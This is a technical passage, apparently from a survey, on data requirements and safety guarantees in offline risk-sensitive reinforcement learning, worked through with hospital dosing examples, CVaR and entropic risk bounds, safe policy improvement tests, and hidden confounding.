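R(π) = (σ + 2) √( (8/n) [ln(20/δ) + d ln(nA²)] ) + r

Here σ is the root-mean-square of 1/μ(π(s)|s) over the recorded patients, d measures how varied the candidate policies are, and r is the share of patients for whom π chooses a treatment doctors would never have given them.

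The loss is at most 2L R(π∗), by the same argument that gave 2Γ(a∗) for a single choice among treatments. Only the best policy, π∗, has to resemble what doctors did. If, for every kind of patient, doctors gave the treatment π∗ chooses with probability at least m, the loss is at most about L√(d/(nm)), ignoring constants and logarithms.

Wan and colleagues conclude that general risk criteria bring "no additional statistical cost" compared with the average. This is correct for the dependence on n, d and m, but it leaves out L. The table gives L for outcomes with a range of D, and the number of patients needed for the same guarantee, again without logarithms. (Wan and colleagues define CVaR as an average over the best outcomes, but the constant for the worst outcomes is the same.)

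| Risk measure | L | L when D = 20 | Patients, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | D | 20 | 1 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | (exp(βD) − 1)/β | 64 | 10 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.05 | D + 3λD² | 80 | 16 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | D/α | 200 | 100 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.5 | (exp(βD) − 1)/β | 44,000 | 4.9 million |

The guarantees are weak in absolute terms too. Suppose doctors chose among five doses at random, and the candidate policies switch from one particular dose to another at some blood-pressure threshold, so that d is 1. With δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of the range of outcomes takes about 3.8 million patients for the average and 460 million for CVaR at level 0.1. The real loss would probably be much smaller, since the constants in the proof allow for the worst case.

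The method still works when doctors never gave some patients the treatment a policy would choose. An earlier pessimistic method for averages gave such a policy an infinite penalty. Wan and colleagues assume the worst outcome for those patients and add r, the share of such patients, to the error limit. In the drug example, an r of 0.02 adds 0.4 to the penalty for the average and 4 to the penalty for CVaR. Another version uses a model's predictions for those patients, and its penalty includes the model's error instead of r.

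The guarantee requires that outcomes have a known range and that the behaviour policy's probabilities are known exactly. A website that randomises its own recommendations can meet the second condition, but a hospital would have to estimate the probabilities from its records, and the guarantee does not allow for errors in those estimates.

### Entropic risk over a whole episode

*Pessimism Meets Risk* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) adapts pessimistic value iteration to entropic risk for problems with several decisions per patient. It assumes a linear Markov decision process with d features and episodes of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The aim is to maximise the entropic risk of the total reward.

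Like Zhang, Hu and Li's offline algorithm, the method uses ordinary regression to estimate the average in an exponential form of the Bellman equation:

exp(−βQ(s, a)) = exp(−βr(s, a)) E[exp(−βV(s′))]

A small estimation error can become large when the learner converts M, the average of exp(−β × return), back into a return. The entropic score is −(1/β) log M, so a small error in M changes the score by about that error divided by βM. If nearly every episode earns the maximum return H, then M is close to exp(−βH), and the conversion multiplies the error by about exp(βH)/β.

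Some of this growth is avoidable. In earlier work on learners that can experiment, measuring errors in the Q-values themselves, instead of their exponentials, had led to an extra factor of exp(βH²). This is about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and H is 10. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by fitting the regression to

exp(βH) (1 − exp(−βV(s′)))

which lies between 0 and exp(βH) − 1 at every step. The learner can then use the usual form of penalty for linear models.

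In the resulting limit on the loss, the factor

(exp(βH) − 1)/β

takes the place of the horizon H. For ten steps and β = 0.1 it is 17 instead of 10, which means about three times as many episodes for the same guarantee. At β = 1 it is about 22,000, which means almost five million times as many.

The basic guarantee requires no particular coverage, because the penalties along the best policy's path account for missing data. The loss grows in proportion to d. Zhang and colleagues reduce this to √d by assuming that the data vary in every direction of the feature space at every step, and a second algorithm, which also estimates variances, reduces the effect of β as well. But the added assumption requires the sort of coverage that pessimism was meant to make unnecessary. When each pair of state and action has its own feature, every action must appear in every state, so a hospital would need to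 have tried every dose on every kind of patient.

### Static guarantees for other risk measures

In their 2026 paper on the optimized certainty equivalent (OCE), Wang and colleagues cover CVaR, the variance penalty and entropic risk with one analysis. Their main results are for S states, n recorded episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. The concentrability coefficient C∗ again measures how well the data cover the best policy. The risk measure enters through L_u, the steepest slope of its utility function between −H and H:

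| Risk measure | L_u |
|---|---|
| Average | 1 |
| CVaR | 1/α |
| Variance penalty | 1 + 2λH |
| Entropic risk | exp(βH) |

For static risk, the algorithm is pessimistic value iteration with the running budget added to the state. The penalty at each step is

2H L_u √( 2 ln(SAHn/δ) / N(s, a) )

where A is the number of actions and N(s, a) is the number of matching records at that step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

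H² L_u √(C∗S/n) + (1 + L_u)g

where g is the spacing of the grid of budgets. For CVaR at level 0.1, L_u is 10, so the same guarantee takes 100 times as many episodes as it does for the average. A grid spacing of 0.01 adds at most 0.11 to the loss.

The number of possible budgets does not appear in the main term, because the learner can use each record for every budget value.

The proof has two limitations. The grid term compares only starting budgets, so it fits best when all rewards are multiples of the grid spacing and later budgets stay on the grid. The main algorithm also assumes that the state and action determine the reward. With random rewards, the learner has to estimate the reward and the next state jointly, because a patient who gets worse may also have a lower reward at that step. Wang and colleagues treat random rewards separately.

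They also extend the analysis to linear models. For entropic risk, the general argument gives a factor of H exp(βH), which is about 220,000 for ten steps and β = 1, while Zhang and colleagues' specialised analysis gives 22,000. The general factor is larger because the argument covers all OCEs at once, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally not the sharpest possible.

### A gap in the dynamic guarantee

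For dynamic risk, Wang and colleagues apply the OCE to the estimated next values at every step and subtract a penalty proportional to

1 + u(H − h) − u(h − H)

at step h, divided by √N(s, a) and ignoring logarithms. They state that the loss is at most the sum of these factors over all steps, times √(C∗S/n). For CVaR the factor is 1 + (H − h)/α, so the stated bound is only moderately larger than the one for the average.

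The proof uses an inequality that does not hold for CVaR. The proof assumes that when the estimated values of the next states are too low, the OCE falls by no more than the average does. Suppose every next state is worth 1, but the learner estimates a value of 0 for one that has a probability of 10%. The average falls by 0.1, but CVaR at level 0.1 falls from 1 to 0, because the undervalued state makes up the whole worst tenth of outcomes.

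Over several steps, dynamic CVaR can give full weight to a state that is rarely reached. Suppose a patient's condition can worsen five times in a row, each time with probability 0.1, and the patient otherwise recovers fully. Only one patient in 100,000 reaches the last stage, where doctors choose between two drugs. Under dynamic CVaR at level 0.1, the worst tenth at each step consists of the patients who get worse, so the value at admission equals the value at the last stage. Choosing the worse drug therefore lowers the value at admission by as much as it lowers the value at the last stage.

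If doctors used both drugs equally often, C∗ is only 2. Yet a million episodes contain about ten patients at the last stage, and each additional stage multiplies the number of episodes needed by ten. The stated bound grows only polynomially with the horizon, so it is too small for CVaR when the chain is long enough.

A correct bound would have to measure coverage under the dual form's reweighted probabilities, which can make each worsening up to ten times as likely. The robust methods of Blanchet and colleagues and of Shi and Chi already require this kind of coverage. The static guarantee does not have this problem because, with the budget in the state, every step uses an ordinary average.

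### Hard cases without a bad tail

All these results say how much data is enough. To show that a certain amount is necessary, theorists construct a family of problems on which every method must fail if it has less. Wang and colleagues give a lower bound of this kind for both static and dynamic risk. On at least one problem in their family, any method's loss is at least a constant times

[u(κH − b∗) − u(−b∗)] √(C∗SH/n)

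where b∗ is the value of b between 0 and κH that maximises

b + (1/(2H)) u(κH − b) + (1 − 1/(2H)) u(−b)

and κ is a fraction chosen in advance. Bahrami and colleagues find this bound hard to interpret because of the free choice of κ and the maximisation inside it. Substituting a particular risk measure is more informative.

For CVaR at level 0.1, the utility u(t) is 10t for negative t and 0 otherwise. If b is between 0 and κH, then u(κH − b) = 0 and u(−b) = −10b. With H = 10, the expression to maximise becomes

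b − 10b × 0.95 = −8.5b

so the best b is 0. The bracket is then u(κH) − u(0) = 0, and the lower bound on the loss is zero. The same happens at every level α below 1 − 1/(2H), which is 0.95 here.

In the hard problems, a patient has a small chance of moving to a permanently good state, which gives a total reward of κH. Otherwise the reward is zero. The best action differs from the others only in making this rare success slightly more likely, which has no effect on the worst tenth of outcomes.

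Wan and colleagues' lower bound for one-step decisions has the same weakness. In their hard problems, the outcome is 1 or 0, and at least a quarter of patients get 0 under every policy. The worst tenth of outcomes are then all 0, so every policy has the same CVaR at level 0.1. Their theorem shows that policies differ in their distributions of outcomes, which implies a loss in the average outcome. They also list CVaR among the measures the theorem covers, but the theorem doesn't imply any loss in CVaR at this level.

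So neither theorem proves that learning a good policy for CVaR at level 0.1 is hard at all, let alone that the factors of 1/α in the upper bounds are necessary. A simple calculation suggests that part of the extra cost is real. Suppose two drugs both fail in about 5% of patients, with an outcome of 0 for failure and 1 for success. For their CVaRs at level 0.1 to differ by ε, their failure rates need to differ by only 0.1ε. The number of patients needed to tell two rates near p apart is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) divided by the squared difference, which here is

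0.05 × 0.95 / (0.1ε)² = 4.75/ε²

Estimating the average takes the most patients when the failure rate is near one half, where it needs 0.25/ε². CVaR therefore needs about 19 times as many patients, and for small α the ratio is about 2/α. The upper bounds of Wan and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues have a ratio of 1/α², or 100 at this level. For a single decision, the standard error in the drug example also suggests 1/α. For longer episodes, these theorems don't establish how a small α combines with the number of states, the horizon and C∗ to determine how much data is needed.

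For entropic risk, Wang and colleagues compare their lower bound with the exponential factor in Zhang and colleagues' result by inserting the utility (exp(βt) − 1)/β. This function is convex, so it describes a risk-seeking learner and violates their own requirement that u be concave. With the risk-averse utility (1 − exp(−βt))/β, the bracket is only about 1.05 when H is 10, β is 1 and κ is one half, compared with 5 for the average. These hard problems become easier for a risk-averse learner as β rises.

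### Why strong entropic risk aversion needs so much data

Bahrami and colleagues prove that an exponential cost is unavoidable for dynamic entropic risk with discounting. Their hard problems include a separate construction for the risk-averse case. For S states, accuracy ε and a coverage coefficient C, any method needs at least a constant times

SC / ((1−γ)β²ε²) × [exp(β/(1−γ)) + exp(−β/(1−γ)) − 2]

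records, or it misses the target with probability at least 1/8 on some problem. C is a slightly milder version of C∗, which limits the best policy's share of any one state and action to 1/S before comparing it with the data.

As β approaches 0, the bracket approaches β²/(1−γ)², and the bound becomes SC/((1−γ)³ε²), the known requirement for the average. The extra cost of risk aversion is therefore

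[exp(x) + exp(−x) − 2] / x², where x = β/(1−γ)

When γ is 0.9, x is 10β, and the largest possible return is 10.

| β | Records needed, relative to the risk-neutral limit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 220 |
| 2 | 1.2 million |

Mild risk aversion requires only 9% more data than risk-neutral learning, but setting the risk-aversion parameter β to 1 requires 220 times as much. How small β must be to count as mild depends on the horizon. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, even β = 0.1 requires 220 times as much data.

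The steep rise comes from how heavily entropic risk weights rare disasters. At β = 1, a return of 0 has exp(10), or about 22,000, times the weight of a return of 10. If one treatment always leads to a return of 10, and another leads to 0 for one patient in 1,000 and 10 for the rest, their averages differ by 0.01, but their entropic scores are 10 and about 6.9. A hospital with this β therefore cares a lot about an event that a few hundred records would probably not contain. No algorithm can make up for the missing data, because the hospital's preference is what makes such rare events matter.

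The theorem covers only long horizons (γ of at least 0.75) and very demanding accuracy targets. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, it applies when ε is at most about 0.0035, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 10. For 1,000 states and C = 5, it then requires about 70 million records. It does not establish how much data a hospital would need to come within 1 of the best score.

Bahrami and colleagues also give an algorithm, which repeats the update

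V(s) ← max over a of { r(s, a) − (γ/β) log Ê[exp(−βV(s′))] − Γ(s, a) }

where Ê is the average over the recorded next states, and replaces negative results with 0. If a state and action have no records, the penalty Γ equals the largest possible return. Otherwise, apart from a negligible term, it is the smaller of that return and

(4√2/β) [ √( (exp(x) + exp(−x) − 2) ℓ/N(s, a) ) + (exp(x) − 1) ℓ/N(s, a) ]

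with ℓ = ln(4SAN/((1−γ)δ)) and N the total number of records. Suppose there are 100 states, five actions and 100 million records, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. At β = 0.1, the penalty for an action falls below the largest possible return of 10 once it has about 1,600 records in that state. At β = 1, this takes about 800,000.

For small ε, the number of records that is enough for this algorithm has the same exponential factor as the lower bound, but it is larger by a factor of

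1 / ((1−γ) d_min)

where d_min is the best policy's share of time in its least visited state. Every state must therefore be reachable under the best policy, which rules out problems where good treatment prevents some conditions altogether. The factor is also larger than it looks. The shares of all S states add up to 1, so d_min is at most 1/S. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.9, the gap between what is enough and what is provably necessary is at least 10,000. Bahrami and colleagues describe their dependence on S as optimal, but this is true only if d_min is treated as a separate quantity.

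The factor of 1/d_min appears because the proof bounds the error in the worst state, however rarely patients reach it. This avoids the mistake in the dynamic OCE proof. In the example of the patient who gets worse five times, d_min is very small, so the bound correctly requires a very large dataset.

An earlier guarantee for the same objective, from Zhang, Hu and Li's *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, does not contain d_min. Bahrami and colleagues translate it to a finite number of states as

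SC_all² exp(2β/(1−γ)) / ((1−γ)⁴β²ε²)

records, where C_all is a coverage coefficient for all policies instead of only the best one. Its exponent is twice as large, which at γ = 0.9 and β = 1 means a factor of 485 million instead of 22,000. Which guarantee is better depends on the data. The newer one has the smaller exponential and needs coverage of only one policy, but a single state that the best policy almost never visits can make it useless. Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove d_min.

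## Guarantees that a new policy is no worse than the old one

The guarantees so far compare a learned policy with the best policy that the data cover. A hospital considering a new dosing rule may only need patients to do at least as well on average as they do now. A method that guarantees this with a stated probability, such as 95%, provides safe policy improvement. Such methods depend on off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how another would perform.

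### Reweighting past patients

Importance weighting gives each recorded episode a weight, which compares how likely its decisions were under the new policy π and under the behaviour policy μ:

w = [π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H)/μ(a_H|s_H)]

The estimated value of π is the average of w × return over all n episodes. The probabilities of the patients' responses are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of w, and the estimate is right on average even if nobody can model the illness. The hospital must know μ's probabilities, and μ must have some chance of taking any action that π might take.

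Suppose a plan fixes the dose at each of ten steps, and clinicians choose the planned dose with probability one half at every step. A patient's record matches the whole plan with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 20 of 20,000 records match. Each matching record gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get 0.

If 80% of patients would survive under the plan, the standard error of the estimate is 0.20. The estimate can also exceed 1. With 25 matching patients, of whom 20 survive, it is 1,024 × 20/20,000 = 1.02. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, so its estimate cannot exceed 1. Here it gives the survival rate among the matching patients, 20/25 = 0.8, and the standard error falls to about 0.09. The weighted estimate is biased, but the bias disappears as data accumulate.

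With 15 steps instead of ten, the hospital should expect less than one matching patient. Jiang and Xie call this problem the curse of horizon. If no single-step ratio π/μ exceeds C, the error is at most about

largest possible return × √(C^H ln(1/δ)/n)

so the number of episodes needed can grow like C^H. A policy close to current practice is much easier to evaluate. If the new policy chose the planned dose 60% of the time instead of always, each ratio would be 1.2 or 0.8, and the 20,000 records would be worth about 13,500 records of patients treated under the new policy itself.

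### Adding a model of the outcomes

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model that predicts returns. For a single decision, it averages the following over all patients:

predicted return under π + w × (actual return − predicted return for the action taken)

The weights now multiply only the model's errors. A good model makes the estimate more stable, and a bad one still leaves it correct on average if the weights are correct. If the hospital also has to estimate μ, the result converges to the true value when either the model or the estimate of μ converges to the truth, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust.

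Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, tested this idea on one-step problems. On one dataset, the doubly robust estimate needed about a tenth as many records as importance weighting for the same error. On another, small samples gave a poor model, and the doubly robust estimate did worse until there were more data. The doubly robust estimate also doesn't remove the curse of horizon. In the ten-step example, the standard error is 0.09 even when the model correctly predicts 80% survival for everyone, because the correction still depends on about 20 patients.

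Fitted Q-evaluation works one decision at a time. It is fitted Q iteration with the new policy's own action in place of the maximum, so the target for each record is

r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the actions a′. After enough rounds, the average Q-value at admission is the estimate. A record no longer has to match the whole plan. In the ten-step example, about 100,000 of the 200,000 recorded decisions agree with the plan, and all of them help.

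This saving depends on the Markov assumption and, in large state spaces, usually on Bellman completeness. Suppose a drug damages the kidneys only after five doses in a row, and the chart does not count doses. Fitted Q-evaluation combines steps from different patients, few of whom had five doses in a row, so it can miss most of the damage. Importance weighting uses each patient's whole history, so the damage would show among the 20 who match. Fitted Q-evaluation also gives an estimate without a lower confidence bound, and many tests for safe improvement use importance weighting instead.

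### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on the rest

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned these estimates into a test. The user sets a minimum average return and an error probability δ, and the method takes three steps:

1. Split: it puts a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search: on the training set, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those it expects to pass the test.
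3. Test: it computes a lower confidence bound for that one policy from the test set. If the bound reaches the minimum, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the hospital keeps its old policy.

The split is necessary because any test can accept a bad policy by mistake. A method that tested two bad policies on the same data with δ = 0.05 could accept at least one of them with probability up to 0.1, and a search may try thousands. A single test on fresh data has an error probability of at most δ, no matter how the search found the candidate. The guarantee would hold even if the candidate came from CQL or CODAC with a badly chosen penalty, which is an advantage over the methods in earlier sections.

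Thomas and colleagues offer three lower confidence bounds. Only one of them is fully safe. It caps each weighted return at a number c, chosen on a small part of the data, and computes

average capped return − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(m−1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ)/m)

where m is the number of test episodes and V is the variance of the capped returns. The cap can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid, and it limits the influence of a few huge weights. The other two bounds use a t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate the error. They are usually tighter, but their error rates can exceed δ.

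Suppose 70% of patients survive under current care, and the ten-step plan would raise this to 80%. The test set has 16,000 patients, of whom about 16 match the plan. With the cap c = 1,024, the two penalties in the safe bound are about 0.6 each, so the bound is below zero, and a smaller cap doesn't make it positive. The hospital therefore gets "No Solution Found". Even if the observed survival rate were exactly 80%, the hospital would need about a million patients in all to accept the plan, or about 280,000 with the t-test.

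The method needs far less data on easier problems. In a standard simulation where a car must rock its way up a hill, the safe bound led to improvements after 900 episodes. When Thomas and colleagues restricted the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, 400 episodes were enough. Across three test problems, one of them based on a large company's advertising data, the bootstrap version accepted improvements after as few as 50 episodes. Every version wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, although δ was 5%.

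Thomas and colleagues also ran the method repeatedly as new data arrived. They put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the corrected limit for ten rounds is 50%.

### Tests that find more improvements

The minimum return in this test is a fixed number. In the experiments, it was an estimate of the old policy's average return. If the estimate is too low, a policy slightly worse than the old one can pass. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) instead computes a lower confidence bound on the difference between the two policies.

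Testing the difference between the two policies can also require less data. Suppose doctors choose between two drugs at random, about 80% of patients survive on either, and the new policy differs from the old one for only a tenth of patients. The other nine tenths add nothing to the estimated difference. The variance of each patient's contribution is therefore about 0.32, compared with 0.96 when the hospital estimates the new policy's survival rate alone, so the test needs about a third as many patients.

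Another weakness is that a single candidate may fail the test when a slightly different one would have passed, and the hospital then keeps its old policy. *CSPI-MT* (2024) found that this often happens when outcomes are noisy and the improvement is small. Its method tests several candidates, each treating patients whose score is above a different cut-off, and adjusts for the number of tests.

### Limits that the user defines

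An average return can hide a harm that the user cares about separately. Thomas and colleagues (2019), writing in the journal *Science*, therefore proposed that users define undesirable behaviour themselves. For each kind of behaviour i, the user supplies a function gᵢ that is positive when a policy behaves badly, and an error probability δᵢ. The designer must then produce an algorithm for which

Pr(gᵢ(learned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ

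Thomas and his colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon. In UMass Amherst's announcement, Thomas gives the example of an insulin pump whose user defines undesirable behaviour as dangerously low blood sugar. The algorithm may improve treatment in other ways only if it can avoid this.

With too little data, no algorithm can guarantee that it will meet the user's limits. An earlier paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), therefore allows an algorithm to return "No Solution Found". An algorithm that always returns this answer is Seldonian but useless, so designers have to look for one that returns it less often. The answer does not certify the old policy either. If the current insulin rule causes low blood sugar too often, the hospital will keep using a rule that violates the hospital's own limit. In some applications,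 "No Solution Found" is not an acceptable answer because someone has to make a decision.

The test is harder to pass when there are several limits. A simple way to handle them is to divide δ by the number of limits. With the normal approximation and δ = 0.05, guarding ten outcomes instead of one takes about 2.5 times as many patients for the same margin of error on each. *SNPL* (2025) addresses the case where a new policy should improve one outcome without harming the others. The data-splitting method it uses for comparison returns to the old policy if any lower bound falls below zero. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) instead uses a weighted set of calibration records to choose a threshold for a score.

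### Copying the old policy where data are thin

The tests above accept or reject a whole policy, but the method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) determines separately for each state and action whether the new policy may differ from the old one. The method, SPIBB, counts how often each state-action pair appears in the dataset. If the count is below a threshold N₀, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action in that state. It can redistribute the remaining probability freely among the state's other actions.

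Suppose 1,000 patients in the same condition received five doses as follows, and N₀ is 100:

| Dose | Records | Old probability | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Low | 300 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Medium | 150 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 |
| High | 40 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Very high | 10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The high dose looks best, but 40 records are too few for the new policy to use it more often. The very high dose looks bad, but the new policy still uses it as often as the doctors did. A pessimistic learner would usually drop both because it gives low value estimates to actions with little data, while SPIBB keeps the doctors' probabilities for those actions. A variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so it would move the very high dose's 1% to the low dose. This variant mostly did better in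 experiments, but only the original has a guarantee.

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For S states and A actions, the new policy's average return falls short of the old policy's by at most

(4V/(1−γ)) √( (2/N₀) ln(2SA × 2^S/δ) ) − estimated gain

where V is the largest possible return in absolute value and the estimated gain is the improvement that the data suggest. In Laroche and colleagues' main experiment, an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, γ is 0.95 and no return exceeds 1. With N₀ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 181. To bring it down to 0.1, N₀ would have to be about 33 million. The theorem thus explains why a higher threshold is safer, but the evidence that thresholds of 10 or 20 are safe comes from the experiments.

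That evidence is fairly strong for small problems. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and trained a policy on each with every method. The old policy's average return was 0.4, and the best possible was 0.6. Ordinary learning without protection improved the average over all datasets but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large datasets, because some actions still had only one or two records. A robust method that planned for the worst plausible model did even worse. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. SPIBB almost always did at least as well as the old policy.

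Laroche and colleagues summarise these results with a CVaR at level 0.01, which here is the average score of the worst 1% of training runs. It measures the danger of an unlucky dataset. Each run's score is its policy's average return, so a method could do well on this measure and still produce policies with disastrous outcomes for some patients.

For larger problems, SPIBB replaces counts with a measure of how close the recorded states are. In a test where a neural network steered a simulated helicopter, ordinary deep Q-learning did much worse than the old policy. SPIBB did better than the old policy on average at thresholds of 1 and above, and in the worst tenth of runs at thresholds of 8 and above. It did less well when the data came from random actions instead of the old policy, and it was not completely safe with 20 or fewer episodes and a threshold of 10 or less. *Safe Policy Improvement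 with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the strict threshold with a softer rule, and reports better safety and average returns. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) combines the copying rule with Seldonian limits on several rewards.

### A variance penalty that is not about patients

Importance-weighted estimates are far less reliable for some policies than for others, so a learner that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick an unreliable one. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, subtract a penalty for this. In terms of rewards, and for one decision per person, their method chooses the policy that maximises

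average of u − λ √(Var(u)/n)

where u is the recorded reward times the importance weight, which they cap at a maximum. The formula resembles the variance penalty from finance, and "risk" is in the name, but in this field risk simply means expected loss. The penalty concerns the variance of u, the weighted reward, and not the variance of what happens to patients.

Suppose drug A gives every patient an outcome of 0.6, and doctors prescribe it to 1% of patients. Drug B gives 60% of patients an outcome of 1 and the rest an outcome of 0, and doctors prescribe it to half of all patients. Both drugs have an average outcome of 0.6. The table shows the penalties with λ = 1, without the cap on the weights.

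| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of patients' outcomes | 0 | 0.24 |
| Variance of u | 35.6 | 0.84 |
| Penalty with 10,000 patients | 0.060 | 0.009 |
| Penalty with 1 million patients | 0.006 | 0.001 |

The method ranks drug B above drug A, although a risk-averse patient would prefer A. For A, u is 60 for the few patients who received the drug and 0 for everyone else, so u has a large variance even though the drug always works equally well. Both penalties also shrink towards zero as records accumulate, whereas a risk-averse objective would go on penalising B. Counterfactual risk minimisation is therefore a form of pessimism. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) make the same distinction in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*. Weighted returns have the right average but can have the wrong variance, so the paper develops a separate estimate for the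 variance of the real returns.

Swaminathan and Joachims found that the penalty significantly reduced errors in tests on four datasets where a program assigns several labels to each item. On the dataset with the most labels, the average number of wrong labels per item fell from 2.81 to 2.20 with one training procedure and from 3.02 to 2.52 with another.

The method can go wrong if the user scales the rewards or the penalty badly. A policy that avoids every recorded action has u = 0 for all records, so its score is 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is the lowest possible estimate, as it should be for a policy about which nothing is known. But if all rewards are negative, or λ is so large that all other policies score below 0, the method will prefer the policy that avoids the data.

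### Testing a CVaR instead of an average

A hospital that cares about its worst outcomes can estimate the whole distribution of returns under the new policy. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, do this by applying the importance weights to a count. For any threshold t, the estimated share of returns at or below t is

(1/n) × (sum of the weights of all episodes with a return of at most t)

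They then compute confidence intervals for this share at several thresholds. The true share never falls as t rises, so the intervals also bound it between thresholds and together form a band around the whole distribution. The lower confidence bound for CVaR is the CVaR of the distribution in the band that puts the most probability on low returns. A hospital can use this bound in the last step of high-confidence policy improvement, accepting a policy only if its worst tenth of outcomes is good enough.

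A single confidence band gives bounds on the average, variance, median and CVaR that all hold at once with probability 1 − δ, so the user can choose the risk measure after seeing the results. The guarantee does not cover choosing the policy after seeing the results, so a hospital that compares many policies still needs fresh data for the final test.

Huang and colleagues derived an explicit error bound for one-step decisions. Suppose doctors gave a treatment to a randomly chosen quarter of patients, outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and there are 20,000 records. With δ = 0.05, the estimated distribution is off by at most 0.087 at any threshold. The same limit applies to the average, but CVaR at level 0.1 may be off by 0.87, which makes the estimate nearly worthless as a guarantee. Reducing that figure to 0.1 would require about 1.4 million records. The ten-step example is worse because only 20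 patients match, so the worst tenth is two people.

Doubly robust estimates of the distribution should help, and they were usually more accurate than importance weighting in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The theory does not yet reflect this, because the error limit for doubly robust estimates is more than three times as wide as the one for importance weighting. A doubly robust estimate can also be negative, or fall as t rises, so Huang and colleagues correct it before computing a risk measure. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. The 2026 one-step method of Wan and colleagues, described earlier, also covers treatments that doctors never gave to some patients.

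Chandak and colleagues tested their bounds on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, among other problems. Their bounds on the average were about as tight as those from an earlier method designed only for averages, and their bounds on the variance often needed a tenth of the data required by a method specialised for variance. The bounds on variance and CVaR took more data to tighten than the bounds on the median. Bootstrap versions were much tighter but are not guaranteed to hold with the stated probability.

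A confidence band around the cumulative distribution of returns can also allow for a change of environment. If the distribution in a second hospital differs from that in the first by at most 0.05 at every threshold, widening the band by 0.05 keeps it valid. But this widening can lower the guaranteed CVaR at level 0.1 by half the range of returns.

### What a better average permits

In the earlier example with three drugs, a hospital could switch from the drug that scores 6 for everyone to the one that scores 10 for 90% of patients and −10 for the rest. With enough data, the new policy would pass any test that compares average scores, but a test that compares CVaR would reject it because one patient in ten would now have the worst possible outcome.

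A CVaR test can still miss harm to a subgroup. Suppose 70% of patients survive under the old policy, whatever their age. The new policy raises survival to 74% for the youngest 90% of patients and lowers it to 50% for the oldest 10%, so overall survival rises to 71.6%. If the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death, CVaR at level 0.1 is 0 under both policies, because more than 10% of patients die under each. Only a separate limit for the oldest patients would reveal the problem, and the hospital would have to test it on 10% of its records.

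The error probability δ limits how often a bad policy passes the test, but it doesn't limit the share of accepted policies that are bad. Suppose 100 hospitals each test one candidate policy with δ = 0.05. Ten candidates are better than current care, and half of those pass. The other 90 are worse, and up to 5% of them pass, which is four or five. Nearly half of the hospitals that change their policy could then be making care worse.

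Even within a group of similar patients, a policy that is no worse on average can save some people and kill others who would have survived under the old policy. If 30% die under each policy, they may be the same people or mostly different ones. It is impossible to tell which from the records, because each patient received only one course of treatment.

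## Assumptions that logged data can break

In medical data, pessimistic learning algorithms and off-policy evaluation both compare patients in the same recorded condition who received different treatments. That comparison is fair only if the record contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

### A cause missing from the chart

Suppose 1,000 patients have charts that look the same, but half are severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside but do not record it, and they give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

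| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All, as recorded | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. The record shows more deaths among patients who got it because most of them were severely ill. If everyone received the drug, 22.5% would die, compared with 30% if no one did. A learner that has only the chart will withhold the drug from everyone, which results in 75 more deaths per 1,000 patients than treating them all. Statisticians call this problem hidden confounding.

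More data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. The 95% interval extends about 4 percentage points either side of 33% with 500 treated patients and 0.13 points with 500,000, and the true value of 22.5% lies far outside both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes between having data that support a precise estimate under a model and having a model strong enough to recover the effect of an intervention. The sample-size results in earlier sections concern only precision.

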